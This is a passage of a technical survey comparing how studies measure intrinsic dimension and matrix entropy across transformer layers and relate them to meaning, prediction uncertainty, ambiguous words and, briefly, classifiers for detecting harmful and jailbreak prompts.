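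Researchers who have made this comparison disagree about which layers contain the most accessible information about meaning. Different groups have located it in layers where dimension is low, where dimension is high, where matrix entropy is low, and in the layers after matrix entropy has started to rise again. Some of these conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the groups measured different sets of states and used different probes.

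### Similar labels at low dimension

Most of the evidence that hidden states can have rich content at low dimension comes from models of proteins and images. A transformer can process a protein as a string of amino acids, or an image as a string of coloured pixels, much as it processes a sentence. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) averaged the hidden states over each string, which gave one point per protein or image at every layer. They estimated the dimension of these points with TwoNN.

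In the ESM-2 protein models, dimension peaked in about the first third of the layers, fell to a long plateau, and rose again near the output. The peak grew with model size, from about 20 at 35 million parameters to 32 at 3 billion, but the plateau stayed between 5 and 7. Earlier researchers had estimated a dimension of 6 to 12 by comparing protein sequences without a neural network, so the plateau may well reflect how much the proteins themselves vary. In the image models, dimension also peaked early, at 25 to 32. In the two larger image models, it then fell to a minimum of 22 at about 40% of the depth before rising to a second, shallower peak.

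Valeriani and colleagues calculated, at each layer, what share of a point's nearest neighbours have the same label as the point. For proteins, they excluded close relatives and used the superfamily as the label. A superfamily is a group of proteins that have a common ancestor but can have very different sequences. The share was about 80% across the plateau but only 40% at the last hidden layer. For images from 300 classes, the share was highest about 40% of the way through the network, where it reached 35% in the largest model. Randomly chosen neighbours would have the same label about 0.3% of the time.

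They compare these models to autoencoders, networks that squeeze data into a compact code and then reconstruct it. In their view, the early layers expand the data, the middle layers compress it into an abstract form, and the late layers restore the detail needed for the output. They therefore recommend using the layer where dimension reaches its first minimum after the peak, which can be found without labels.

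Their main evidence on language is a preliminary experiment with Llama-2-70B on sentences labelled by sentiment. The dimension curve had three peaks and two minima. Label agreement was highest at the first minimum, at 30% of the model's depth. This matches their account's prediction, but the result comes from one model and one dataset.

### Grammar and meaning at the peak

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in a larger study of language models, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They measured OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which all have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens, which could end mid-sentence, from each of three corpora (novels, Wikipedia articles and a mixed collection called the Pile). They kept only the last token's hidden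 state and used GRIDE to estimate dimension on sets of 10,000 states, typically from the distances to the 32nd and 64th neighbours, a scale at which the estimate was fairly stable.

The dimension was on the order of 10 throughout. In four models the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another peak near the output, lower than the main one except in OLMo. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models tested.

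The peak depends on both word order and training. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus before cutting it into sequences, dimension stayed low at every layer, although shuffling raises the dimension of the tokens within a single prompt. They chose the neighbourhood size separately for ordinary and shuffled text, and the two sizes sometimes differed by a factor of four. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the size for shuffled text was larger in some cases and smaller in others. During Pythia's training, dimension rose at all layers and the peak became sharper. The claim that untrained models have no peak is based only on checkpoints from this one model family.

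To find out what the layers contain, they trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 200 units, on each of five tasks:

| Task | What the probe must determine | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | Which of five ranges the length falls into | Surface |
| Word Content | Which of 1,000 given words the sentence contains | Surface |
| Bigram Shift | Whether two neighbouring words have traded places | Syntax |
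| Coordination Inversion | Whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | Meaning |
| Odd Man Out | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | Meaning |

Accuracy on sentence length began to fall sharply at or shortly before the start of the peak in dimension. Accuracy on word content dropped after the first few layers and partly recovered after the peak. On the other three tasks, which include Odd Man Out (an example is "The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility"), accuracy reached its maximum, or came close, within the peak and then stayed fairly constant. Linear classifiers that detected toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews followed the same pattern.

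OPT provides the most useful evidence for a link between dimension and content. Its peak in dimension comes about ten layers later than in the other models, and so do the loss of information about length and the best results on syntax and meaning. If these changes happened at a fixed depth in every 32-layer model, they would not have moved with the peak.

The peak seems to mark where this information first becomes easy to extract, rather than where there is most of it. Accuracy stays high after dimension falls, so a layer doesn't need high dimension to contain the information. Probes for verb tense and for whether the subject or object is singular or plural were close to perfect at every layer, so part of the linguistic analysis may be complete well before the peak. Cheng and colleagues excluded these tests because of the high accuracy, which they suspected came from accidental regularities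 in the data rather than from grammar.

Another of their tests does not require choosing a property in advance. They found each text's nearest neighbour at one layer, then ranked how close that neighbour was at another layer. The information imbalance is twice the average rank divided by the number of texts. It is near 0 if nearest neighbours at one layer are also close at the other, and near 1 if they are no closer than chance. Neighbours at the peak were a poor guide to neighbours in the model's first layer. Between different models, however, the score was often below 0.1 where their peaks overlapped, which means an average rank below 500 out of 10,000. The models therefore arrange texts in similar ways at their peaks, though scores this low also occurred elsewhere. The score does not show what the shared arrangement is based on.

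### Do better models have higher peaks?

Cheng and colleagues also compared the peak with average surprisal, which is lower in models that predict text better. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, surprisal had a rank correlation of −0.46 with the height of the peak (p = 0.09) and 0.65 with the depth at which the peak begins (p = 0.01). Models with higher and earlier peaks tended to predict better, but only the result for depth was statistically significant. They suggest that a model that finishes analysing its input early has more layers left to refine its prediction.

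The 15 points come from only five models, so they are not independent, and the p-values probably overstate the evidence. With five independent points, a rank correlation would have to be perfect to reach the usual 5% threshold. The three latest peaks all come from OPT. Surprisal per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is an unreliable way to compare models with different vocabularies. The correlations justify studying more models, but not using the dimension curve as a measure of quality.

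### Why the probes disagree

Cheng and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Valeriani and colleagues to two differences in method: whether the study used the last token or an average over all tokens, and whether it trained classifiers or counted labels among nearest neighbours.

The choice of probe can produce exactly this kind of disagreement. Suppose each text belongs to one of two classes. The average states of the classes are 4 apart along one direction, and within each class the states vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A linear classifier that uses only the informative direction is right 98% of the time, however many other directions there are. Nearest neighbours depend on all the directions at once:

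| Number of directions | Average squared distance, same class | Average squared distance, different classes | Typical deviation, same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 | 6 |
| 100 | 200 | 216 | 28 |

With 100 directions, 95 of them uninformative, the difference between the classes is smaller than the ordinary variation in distance, so a near neighbour is more likely to have the wrong label. If a later layer removed those 95 directions, label agreement would rise and dimension would fall, even though the layer added no information about the class. A nearest-neighbour probe therefore tends to give higher scores to low-dimensional layers.

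Both findings could be correct if information about meaning becomes extractable while dimension rises, and then accounts for more of the distance between texts as irrelevant variation disappears. However, the depths do not match neatly. Label agreement in Llama-2-70B was highest at 30% of the depth, while the peak in dimension in four of the smaller models lasted from roughly 20% to 60%. Neither group tested this explanation by applying both probes to the same hidden states.

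### Middle layers as text embeddings

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, which software can use to search, sort or compare texts. Skean and colleagues produced embeddings from every layer of several models and scored them on 32 tasks from MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) similarly reports a gain of at least 2% from the best intermediate layer in three architectures.

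In Pythia, the matrix entropy of a prompt's tokens is also lowest in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues infer that these layers discard noise while preserving what matters for the tasks. The link between entropy and quality is weaker than this suggests. Entropy was not among the strongest predictors of task scores when they compared several measures across the layers of Pythia-410M. The strongest were two measures of how well a representation withstands small changes such as typing errors, and one of how sharply the path from token to token turns. Any two curves that bend near the middle of a network will also correlate across its layers, even if neither affects the other. *Does Representation Matter?* reports a correlation of −0.43 in Llama3-8B between entropy and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The paper calls this strongly negative, but a linear relation of that size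 would account for only 18% of the variance.

Their mathematical results do not predict the finding either. They prove that, under certain assumptions, low entropy within prompts limits how well a model can separate different prompts. The layers with the lowest entropy would then produce worse embeddings. One of the assumptions, that all states have the same length, is far from true in models where massive activations cause the low entropy.

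Matrix entropy also lacks a consistent interpretation. Skean and colleagues treat low values in the middle layers as a sign of useful filtering. But when they found higher values in Qwen2.5-Math than in the general-purpose Qwen2.5, they concluded that the mathematical model preserves more context for reasoning. *Surfing the Activation Wave* favors high-entropy layers when selecting hidden states for speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a faster model draft tokens for the main model to check. Because entropy is also high at the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the selection rule only considers layers after the middle. This restriction would be unnecessary if high entropy reliably indicated useful content.

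### Compression and expansion in the same model family

During training, the matrix entropy of Pythia-410M's middle layers falls, while the intrinsic dimension of Pythia-6.9B rises at all layers. One could describe training as compressing the middle layers by the first measure and expanding them by the second. The models differ in size, but both results could hold in a single model, because the entropy is computed from the tokens within one prompt and the intrinsic dimension from the last tokens of thousands of texts.

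Changes to the input can also have different effects because they alter different properties of the text. When Skean and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary, matrix entropy rose, mainly in the first few layers. Random replacement removes the repeated common words of ordinary text, so the prompt's vectors are more varied before the model processes them. Shuffling a corpus changes only the word order and keeps the word frequencies. The rise with random replacement and the fall with shuffling therefore need not conflict.

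The choice of measure also affects explanations of the valley. Skean and colleagues attribute it to training on next-token prediction. BERT, which sees the entire text at once and learns to fill in missing words, keeps a fairly high entropy throughout. Among five image models, only the one trained to predict the next patch of an image had a valley. The ESM-2 protein models also learn by filling in gaps, yet in the largest one intrinsic dimension falls from 32 to less than 8. Next-token training may therefore be necessary for a valley in matrix entropy, but intrinsic dimension can fall without it.

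### The dispute over the middle layers

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, challenge the claim that the middle layers are best. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, and two models trained to produce embeddings. They found that both the wording and the meaning of a text were hard to extract at 40% to 60% of the depth, where matrix entropy reaches its minimum and starts to recover.

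A linear map trained at each layer to identify which token the model had received at a position tested how well the layer preserved wording. Its accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle, somewhat better afterwards, and lower again near the output. The MTEB benchmark tested how well each layer captured meaning. Scores on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, stalled or fell in the middle layers, and then recovered. The best scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always in the final one.

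A further test used groups of three sentences. One group contains a sentence about people standing near a table with open pizza boxes, a paraphrase of it, and a near-copy in which the boxes are closed. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the near-copy. The pass rate often dipped in the middle layers when embeddings were averaged over all tokens, but levelled off or rose only slowly there when last-token embeddings were used. Shared words caused errors throughout the network, even in the models trained to produce embeddings.

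Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the most compressed layers do not represent meaning best, and that later layers represent it better as entropy rises again. They agree with Skean and colleagues that the last layer is often not the best, but they place the best layer much later in the network than Skean and colleagues do.

Several differences could contribute to this disagreement:

- **Models.** The layer-by-layer tests in the two studies have no model in common. Skean and colleagues measured entropy mostly in models with at most a billion parameters, while Rizwan and colleagues used newer models with 3 to 12 billion.
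- **Tasks.** Rizwan and colleagues found no dip for clustering or reranking, which make up 10 of the 32 tasks in the other study. The other 22 are of kinds where they did find one, so the selection of tasks is at most a partial explanation.
- **Location.** If scores dip at half the depth, the best layer can lie shortly before the dip or well after it. "Around the middle" is too vague a description to distinguish a layer at 40% from one at 60%.

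Averaging could also create a dip, because a massive activation at the first token can dominate the average and make the embeddings of different sentences nearly identical. This could have affected the scores only if the average included the first token. Averaging cannot explain the whole pattern, because the test of wording used one token at a time and the last-token embeddings also stopped improving.

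These results also conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose linear classifiers for toxic comments reached their best accuracy by this depth and kept it. Rizwan and colleagues' classification tasks include toxic conversations, but their scores dipped. The studies differ in model, in pooling (last token or average) and in how they trained the classifier, so we can't tell which difference is responsible. In one of Rizwan and colleagues' tasks, identifying which sense of an ambiguous word a text uses, the late layers of two versions of Gemma 3 did no better than the early ones, although accuracy still fell in the middle layers and then recovered.

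Across the four main studies, the measured states, the probes and the best layers all vary:

| Study | States measured for dimension | Measure | Test of content | Best layers for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | One average per sequence | TwoNN | Labels of nearest neighbours | First minimum after the peak |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of each text | GRIDE | Trained classifiers | From the peak onwards |
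| Skean and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Matrix entropy | 32 embedding tasks | Often around the middle |
| Rizwan and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Matrix entropy | Token identity, embedding tasks, paraphrases | Usually the last few |

### What a peak or valley says about content

Dimension curves cannot settle these disputes, because claims about a layer's content depend on which hidden state belongs to which text, and dimension measures ignore that pairing. If we randomly reassign 10,000 hidden states from one layer among their texts, the set of points stays the same, so every dimension measure gives the same value. But a probe trained on the shuffled pairs can do no better than chance on new texts. Cheng and colleagues ran an equivalent control by shuffling the labels in their probing tasks, and accuracy was at chance at every layer.

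A peak in dimension shows only that a particular set of states varies locally in more directions at those layers than at others. The experiments with shuffled text and training checkpoints also show that the extra directions depend on word order and on what the model has learned. They don't establish whether those directions encode grammar, topic, or expectations about the next few words, all of which remain possible. A valley in matrix entropy supports an even weaker conclusion, because a single state with a very large norm can produce it.

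A probe can connect the hidden states to a property of the text, but a low score does not prove that the information is missing. In a model with causal masking, earlier positions cannot access a later token, so its identity can reach the later layers at its own position only through the hidden states there. Rizwan and colleagues found that this identity becomes harder to extract in the middle layers and easier again after them. Unless the model has inferred the token from its context, the middle layers must still have contained the information, encoded in a way that the linear probe could not use.

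A probe's scores and a dimension curve can change at the same layer without one change causing the other. One of the embedding models that Rizwan and colleagues studied, KaLM, is a modified Gemma 3 in which every token can attend to all the others, including later ones. Its matrix entropy stays roughly constant with depth, yet it has a similar weak region in the middle layers. The similarity is imperfect, because the embedding models' scores for meaning level off or rise slowly in this region rather than fall. Still, a drop in entropy is evidently not necessary for the middle layers to do poorly on these tests.

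## Experiments that took both measures on the same models

Researchers can compare a prediction readout with a dimension measure in the same model in two ways. The first is to track both across the layers and check whether they change at the same depth. This gives only one point per layer, and both curves are fairly smooth, so they can line up by chance. The second is to stay at one layer and check whether texts whose hidden states have a higher dimension also have less certain predictions. This can use thousands of texts, but each text's dimension has to be estimated from the hidden states of its own tokens.

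### Accuracy and dimension on multiple-choice questions

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (November 2025) took both measures at each layer of 28 open models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B. It used ten sets of multiple-choice questions on grammar, news topics, film reviews, cause and effect, and academic subjects. Each set had 872 to 7,600 questions, which the models had to answer with the letter of an option. At each layer, the study collected the last token's hidden state for every question and used GRIDE to estimate the dimension of the set from the distances to the 20th and 40th neighbours. It also used the logit lens to measure how often the state decoded to the correct letter.

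The dimension mostly stayed between 5 and 37, although the hidden states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. It typically rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Accuracy often jumped at the peak or shortly after. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, accuracy always rose most steeply after the peak. The researchers suggest that models compress information just before reaching an answer, but they call the evidence correlational.

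This order would be likely even if the two events were unrelated. The peak usually lies near the middle of the network, while the logit lens often cannot decode the final prediction until much later, as in most of the Qwen2.5 models that Hu and colleagues measured. A better test would be whether models with an unusually late peak also have an unusually late jump in accuracy. OPT-6.7B would be a good candidate because its dimension peaks about ten layers later than in similar models, but it was not among the 28 models.

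The jump may also mark the layer where the logit lens can first decode the answer, rather than the layer where the model computes it. In Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, trained classifiers extracted information about the answer from middle layers where the lens could not yet decode it.

The two curves also describe different vectors. The clear hump is in the dimension of the feedforward outputs, while accuracy is measured from the residual stream. If the feedforward outputs at layer 15 have a high dimension, that layer adds something different to the state of each question, but the addition may be small compared with the existing state or have no effect on which letter ranks first. Comparing accuracy with the dimension of the residual stream would avoid this problem, but the peaks there are less clear.

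The researchers also describe the hump inconsistently. In the main text, they write that it emerges only where accuracy rises well above the baseline. In the appendix, they report it for all their experiments on real-world questions, including those with models that can only guess. GPT-2 Small, for example, scored 48.9% on COPA, a two-option test of cause and effect. If a model that cannot answer the questions has the same hump, the hump does not indicate a decision. The researchers describe the dimension curve for MMLU's science questions as fairly flat, without a prominent compression phase, yet in the same paragraph they report a "striking alignment" between peaks and jumps on MMLU.

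### A trough instead of a peak

The pattern changed when models had to produce an answer instead of choosing a letter. The researchers gave Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters questions such as "What is 23 plus 14?" and measured the dimension of the residual stream at ten points during training. In the larger models, accuracy began to rise immediately after the dimension reached a low point.

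This doesn't strictly contradict the multiple-choice result, because if a curve peaks before its trough, a rise in accuracy after the trough also comes after the peak. But it undermines the idea that the peak marks the start of a decision. If peaks and troughs both count as signs that an answer is about to emerge, most curves will contain a sign before accuracy rises.

In another task, the models had to continue "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with two digits that make a later year. The larger Pythia models became more accurate from the first layers on, while their dimension curves changed little. A model therefore does not seem to need a pronounced expansion and compression before the answer to this task can be decoded.

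### Last-layer dimension and accuracy across models

Even in the last layer, most of the variation evidently concerns something other than the choice of letter. Choosing between two letters requires one dimension, and choosing among four requires at most three, so we might expect very low dimensions there if compression reflected the decision itself. The lowest last-layer value in the published results is 9.4, for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a set of film reviews with two options. This value was measured on feedforward outputs rather than complete hidden states.

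The researchers also checked whether more accurate models have a lower dimension at the last layer. They did this for the six Llama models and then for models from several families that beat the random baseline. The table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlations:

| Questions | Llama models | Models above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| COLD (cause and effect) | −0.20 | −0.75 |
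| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| AG News (news topics) | −0.71 | −0.28 |
| MMLU, science | −0.31 | 0.04 |
| MMLU, humanities | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| MMLU, social sciences | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| MMLU, other | −0.44 | 0.06 |

They conclude that the correlation disappears among models above the baseline. It does on six sets of questions, but it remains strong on the other three.

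The strong correlations are based on very few models, however. The published figures for just four models (Llama 2 13B, its chat version, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B) exactly reproduce the correlation of −0.81 on Rotten Tomatoes. This selection leaves out Phi 2, which had the highest accuracy (78.6%), and adding it weakens the correlation to −0.54. With only four models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Last-layer dimension is therefore not a reliable guide to accuracy, even on the questions where it seems to work.

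Adding solved examples to the prompt also lowered the last-layer dimension, which the researchers interpret as more efficient compression. In arithmetic tests with up to 50 examples, accuracy generally improved as the dimension fell, but some of the smaller Pythia models became less accurate after a certain number of examples. The dimension may also fall because a longer shared format makes the prompts more alike, so their last-token states vary less whether or not the answers improve. Examples with deliberately wrong answers would help distinguish the two explanations, because they lengthen the shared format without teaching the task.

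### Less predictable prompts have higher-dimensional states

Viswanathan and colleagues compared prompts rather than layers. They took 2,244 texts from the Pile, cut each to its first 1,024 tokens so that length could not affect the estimate, and ran them through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. For each prompt, they calculated the average surprisal and used GRIDE to estimate the dimension of its tokens' hidden states at every layer. In all four models, prompts with a higher dimension in the early layers and beyond tended to have higher average surprisal. Two other estimators gave the same result in Llama. The correlation was weaker when GRIDE used only the two nearest neighbours.

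Their explanation starts at the output. The log dimension of the last hidden states correlates at 0.98 with that of the logits, as expected, because the unembedding matrix is linear. In Llama, the log dimension of the logits correlates at 0.6 with the average prediction entropy. If both correlations come from the same prompts, the log dimension of the last hidden states must correlate with entropy at between 0.43 and 0.75. Dimension and entropy are therefore linked at the output, but a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variance.

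The link is harder to explain in the early layers, because the model computes its final predictions much later. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that the dimensions at earlier layers and at the last layer have a correlation above 0.6. That correlation isn't enough on its own to explain the link, because if A correlates with B at 0.6 and B with C at 0.6, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

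The early correlation could come from a property of the text that affects both measures. A table or log file that repeats the same few tokens is easy to predict, and its hidden states may vary in few directions from the start. The Pile combines 22 sources, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between types of document. Computing the correlation separately for each source, or among prompts with similar numbers of distinct tokens, would show how much of it remains.

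### Entropy decoded at the same layer

Surprisal depends on the final output, so it does not show what an intermediate layer would predict. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore also decoded the hidden states with the tuned lens and averaged the entropy over each prompt's tokens. They then correlated this average with the log dimension at the same layer:

| Models | Correlation between dimension and decoded entropy |
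|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Large and XL | Above 0.5 from the early layers on |
| Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | Above 0.5 from the middle layers on |
| Llama 3 8B | About −0.5 near layer 20, positive only in late layers |
| OPT 6.7B | Positive only in late layers |

Near layer 20 of Llama, prompts with higher-dimensional states therefore tend to have more certain intermediate predictions but less certain final ones, so decoded entropy at that layer can't be a very good indicator of final uncertainty. For example, if dimension correlated at 0.5 with surprisal and at −0.5 with decoded entropy, the correlation between surprisal and decoded entropy could not exceed 0.5.

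Viswanathan and colleagues leave explaining the negative correlation to future work. Model size is not the explanation, because Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B are almost equally large and behave differently. The lens may contribute, because its fixed map might produce overconfident predictions for unusual texts whose states also have a high dimension. Decoding the same states with the logit lens would be a simple check. If the sign changed, the negative correlation would depend on the readout and could not be a general relation between the geometry of Llama's states and its uncertainty.

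### Why shuffling has opposite effects

Shuffling raises the dimension of the tokens within a prompt but lowers the dimension of last-token sets. The coherence of unshuffled text can explain both effects. Tokens within one text share a subject, a style and often a few recurring names, so their hidden states have a lot in common, which should lower the dimension within a prompt. These features differ between texts. The last tokens of a recipe and a court ruling, for example, come with different topics and different likely continuations, which should raise the dimension across a collection of texts.

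Shuffling weakens both effects. Afterwards, each set consists of tokens with scrambled context, whether they come from one prompt or from thousands. We would expect this to bring the lower prompt-token dimension and the higher last-token dimension closer together, and the directions of the observed changes fit this account. A proper test would compare sets with the same number of states, the same amount of context before each token and the same neighbourhood size. In the existing comparison, each last token had at most 19 tokens before it, while most tokens in the full prompts had hundreds.

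Partial shuffling supports the view that coherence within a prompt affects dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues divided a prompt into blocks of 256, 64, 16 or 4 tokens and rearranged the blocks, or shuffled every token individually. The peak in dimension rose as the blocks got smaller. Large blocks keep most sentences intact, so the measure responds to the degree of disruption, not only to complete scrambling.

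In another test, they kept the word order of Wikipedia texts but replaced some words with random ones. Replacing 10% of the words already raised the dimension in Llama, and the increase levelled off once random words made up about half the text. Random words also make the vocabulary more varied, so part of the increase could already be present in the starting vectors. But the largest differences appeared at about layers 3 to 9 and 19 to 29, which suggests that the model's processing of context also contributes.

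### Why better models can have higher dimensions

Across prompts, a higher dimension goes with worse prediction. Across models, Cheng and colleagues found a tendency in the opposite direction. Viswanathan and colleagues bring together several results on dimension and surprisal, most of them for OPT-6.7B. The last-token figures come from Cheng and colleagues' study and from earlier work by the same group:

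| What varies | States | Estimator | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collections, in OPT | Last tokens | ESS | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Text collections, in OPT | Last tokens | TwoNN | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Models and text collections | Last tokens | GRIDE, distant neighbours | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| Individual prompts, in OPT | Tokens of one prompt | TwoNN | 0.69 | below 0.01 |
| Individual prompts, in OPT | Tokens of one prompt | GRIDE, neighbours 4 and 8 | 0.73 | below 0.01 |

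The signs are compatible because one comparison varies the text and the other varies the model. When the same model reads a less predictable text, its surprisal rises and it has more varied material to represent. A better model reading the same texts has lower surprisal, but it can detect more differences between them, so its hidden states vary in more ways. Cheng and colleagues' finding that dimension rose during Pythia's training fits the second case.

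The type of set might also explain the change of sign, since the prompt results use all the tokens of one text and the comparison across models uses last tokens. The ESS result for OPT is evidence against this, because it uses last tokens from a single model and the correlation is still positive. This evidence is weak because TwoNN estimates show almost no relation in the same model, and the negative correlation across models isn't statistically significant. Measuring the tokens of the same 2,244 prompts in many models of different quality would separate the two explanations. If model quality explains the change, better models should have higher dimensions on the same prompts.

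### Detecting malicious prompts with either measure

Both measures vary with the kind of text a model receives, so either can help classify prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues computed the dimension of each prompt at every layer of Llama 3 8B and trained a logistic regression on these values to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones before the model generates any text. They trained a separate classifier on the tuned-lens entropies. The prompts came from three public collections, which they call Malicious, Jailbreak and Attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to make a model ignore its safety rules. The main test used 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, and further tests used shorter ones.

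The table shows the accuracy in the main test and for prompts of 400 to 500 tokens. Guessing would give 0.50 in the main test.

| Collection | Dimension, 500–1,000 tokens | Entropy, 500–1,000 tokens | Dimension, 400–500 tokens | Entropy, 400–500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Jailbreak | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Attack | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

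On the Jailbreak collection, dimension does better by 27 percentage points in the test with longer prompts, while entropy does better by 30 in the test with shorter ones. Fewer tokens make dimension estimates noisier, which could explain why dimension does worse on short prompts, but not why entropy does so much better on them than on longer ones. Averaging over more tokens should, if anything, make the entropy values more stable.

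The conflict would disappear if the two Jailbreak values in the main test had been swapped by accident. A similar irregularity appears for prompts of 500 to 600 tokens, where dimension does better than entropy on the other two collections, although it does worse at every shorter length. The published results don't show whether any values are in the wrong place. Rerunning the experiment with the public code could settle this, but until then the Jailbreak figures can't support a ranking of the two measures.

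The high accuracy on the Attack collection is also hard to interpret, because its harmless examples are ordinary documents from the Pile. The classifier may be separating chatbot prompts from articles and code rather than detecting harmful intent. In all three collections, it may also be relying on prompt length, which varies here and can affect the estimated dimension.

Both classifiers usually beat two existing safety models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which scored between 0.52 and 0.80 in the main test. That comparison favours the new classifiers because they were trained on examples from the same collections as the test prompts. Testing a classifier on a collection it was not trained on is more relevant, and Viswanathan and colleagues report that the dimension classifier did well on this test, particularly when they trained it on the Malicious or Attack collection.

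They also describe the two kinds of feature as complementary. Showing this would require testing whether a classifier that uses both is more accurate than the better of the two single-measure classifiers. Each measure could be highly accurate separately even if both detect the same differences in style.

### Ambiguous words

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, from August 2026, compares how far apart two hidden states are with how much their predictions differ. The researchers placed ambiguous words in pairs of sentences, such as one about a river bank and one about depositing money. For each model, they used 156 to 167 pairs with unrelated meanings and 86 to 94 pairs with related ones, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. These are the typical cosine distances between the two states of a word with unrelated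 meanings (means for GPT-2, medians for the others):

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The distances fell after the middle layers, but the KL divergence between the decoded predictions was highest in the late layers. The cosine distance between the logits kept growing only in GPT-2. In Llama and Qwen, it also fell in the late layers.

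The researchers conclude that the predictions differ most where the states are closest together. This overstates how close the states are, because the late-layer distances are no smaller than the early ones in any of the models. The researchers also chose pairs whose next-token predictions clearly differed, which guaranteed some divergence at the output.

The late fall in distance does not imply a fall in dimension. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two states, measured from the origin. The states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding the vector (0, 0, 2) to both reduces that distance to 0.2, although the difference between them stays the same. If a late layer adds the same large vector to every state, the cosine distances can shrink while the centred participation ratio and every neighbour estimate stay the same.

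The growth in KL divergence may be partly an artefact of skipping the final normalization. According to the description of the method, the researchers multiplied the hidden states directly by the unembedding matrix, with no mention of normalizing them first. Without normalization, hidden states with larger norms would produce larger logits and more extreme probabilities. For example, logits of (2, 0) and (0, 2) give a KL divergence of 1.5, while (10, 0) and (0, 10) give 10. Hidden-state norms usually grow with depth, so the divergence would increase even if the directions of the states stayed the same. This could explain why the divergence averaged over 16 in GPT-2's late layers and became infinite in Llama's.

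The researchers tested whether late states still matter by replacing a word's state in one sentence with its state from the other. After replacements in the late layers, about 95% of the top ten predicted tokens matched those of the other sentence. This confirms that states a modest angle apart can lead to very different predictions. But at the last layer, the result follows from the architecture, because the prediction at a position depends only on the state there.

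Causal masking creates a more basic problem with some of the sentences. One pair used in all three models is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The two sentences are identical up to and including "pen", so the states at that word must be identical at every layer. Such pairs can contribute only zeros unless the researchers measured a later position. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the state at "bank" cannot contain the information that the sentence is about a river, because "river" comes later.

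For other pairs, the distance may reflect different preceding words rather than different meanings. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances in Llama were much smaller, at 0.11 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.19 in the late ones. But these sentences share nearly all their words, unlike most of the ambiguous pairs. The distances also rose and then partly fell, although "cat" has the same meaning in both sentences, so this pattern is not specific to ambiguous words. A closer control would use a word with one meaning in two unrelated sentences and check whether its states move apart and converge as much as those of ambiguous words.

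## Testing whether a measured change matters to the computation

Both kinds of measure would register information in a hidden state even if the model never used it again. Attention normally reads other positions through vectors called keys and values, which each layer computes from the current hidden states. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, however, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse the keys and values of earlier layers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) points out that later computation therefore does not read the hidden states from layer 23 onward at non-final positions. One could still decode these states or estimate their dimension, but deleting them would not change the next token of a reply.

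To find out whether later layers use what a measure has detected, researchers change the states or the layers and observe the output. Four kinds of intervention suit different claims:

| Intervention | Claim it can test | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a state with one from another input | The state at this layer carries the answer | The model gives the other input's answer | The answer stays the same |
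| Add a vector to a state | A readout has found the layer or direction where a concept acts | The output changes as the concept predicts, more than it does at other layers or with a random vector | Other layers or random vectors work as well |
| Remove a layer | The layers in a dimension peak do special work | A specific ability suffers more than when layers outside the peak are removed | The damage is as great elsewhere |
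| Project states onto fewer dimensions | The model uses only k directions | Predictions survive the projection | Predictions fail although most of the variance remains |

### Replacing one state at a time

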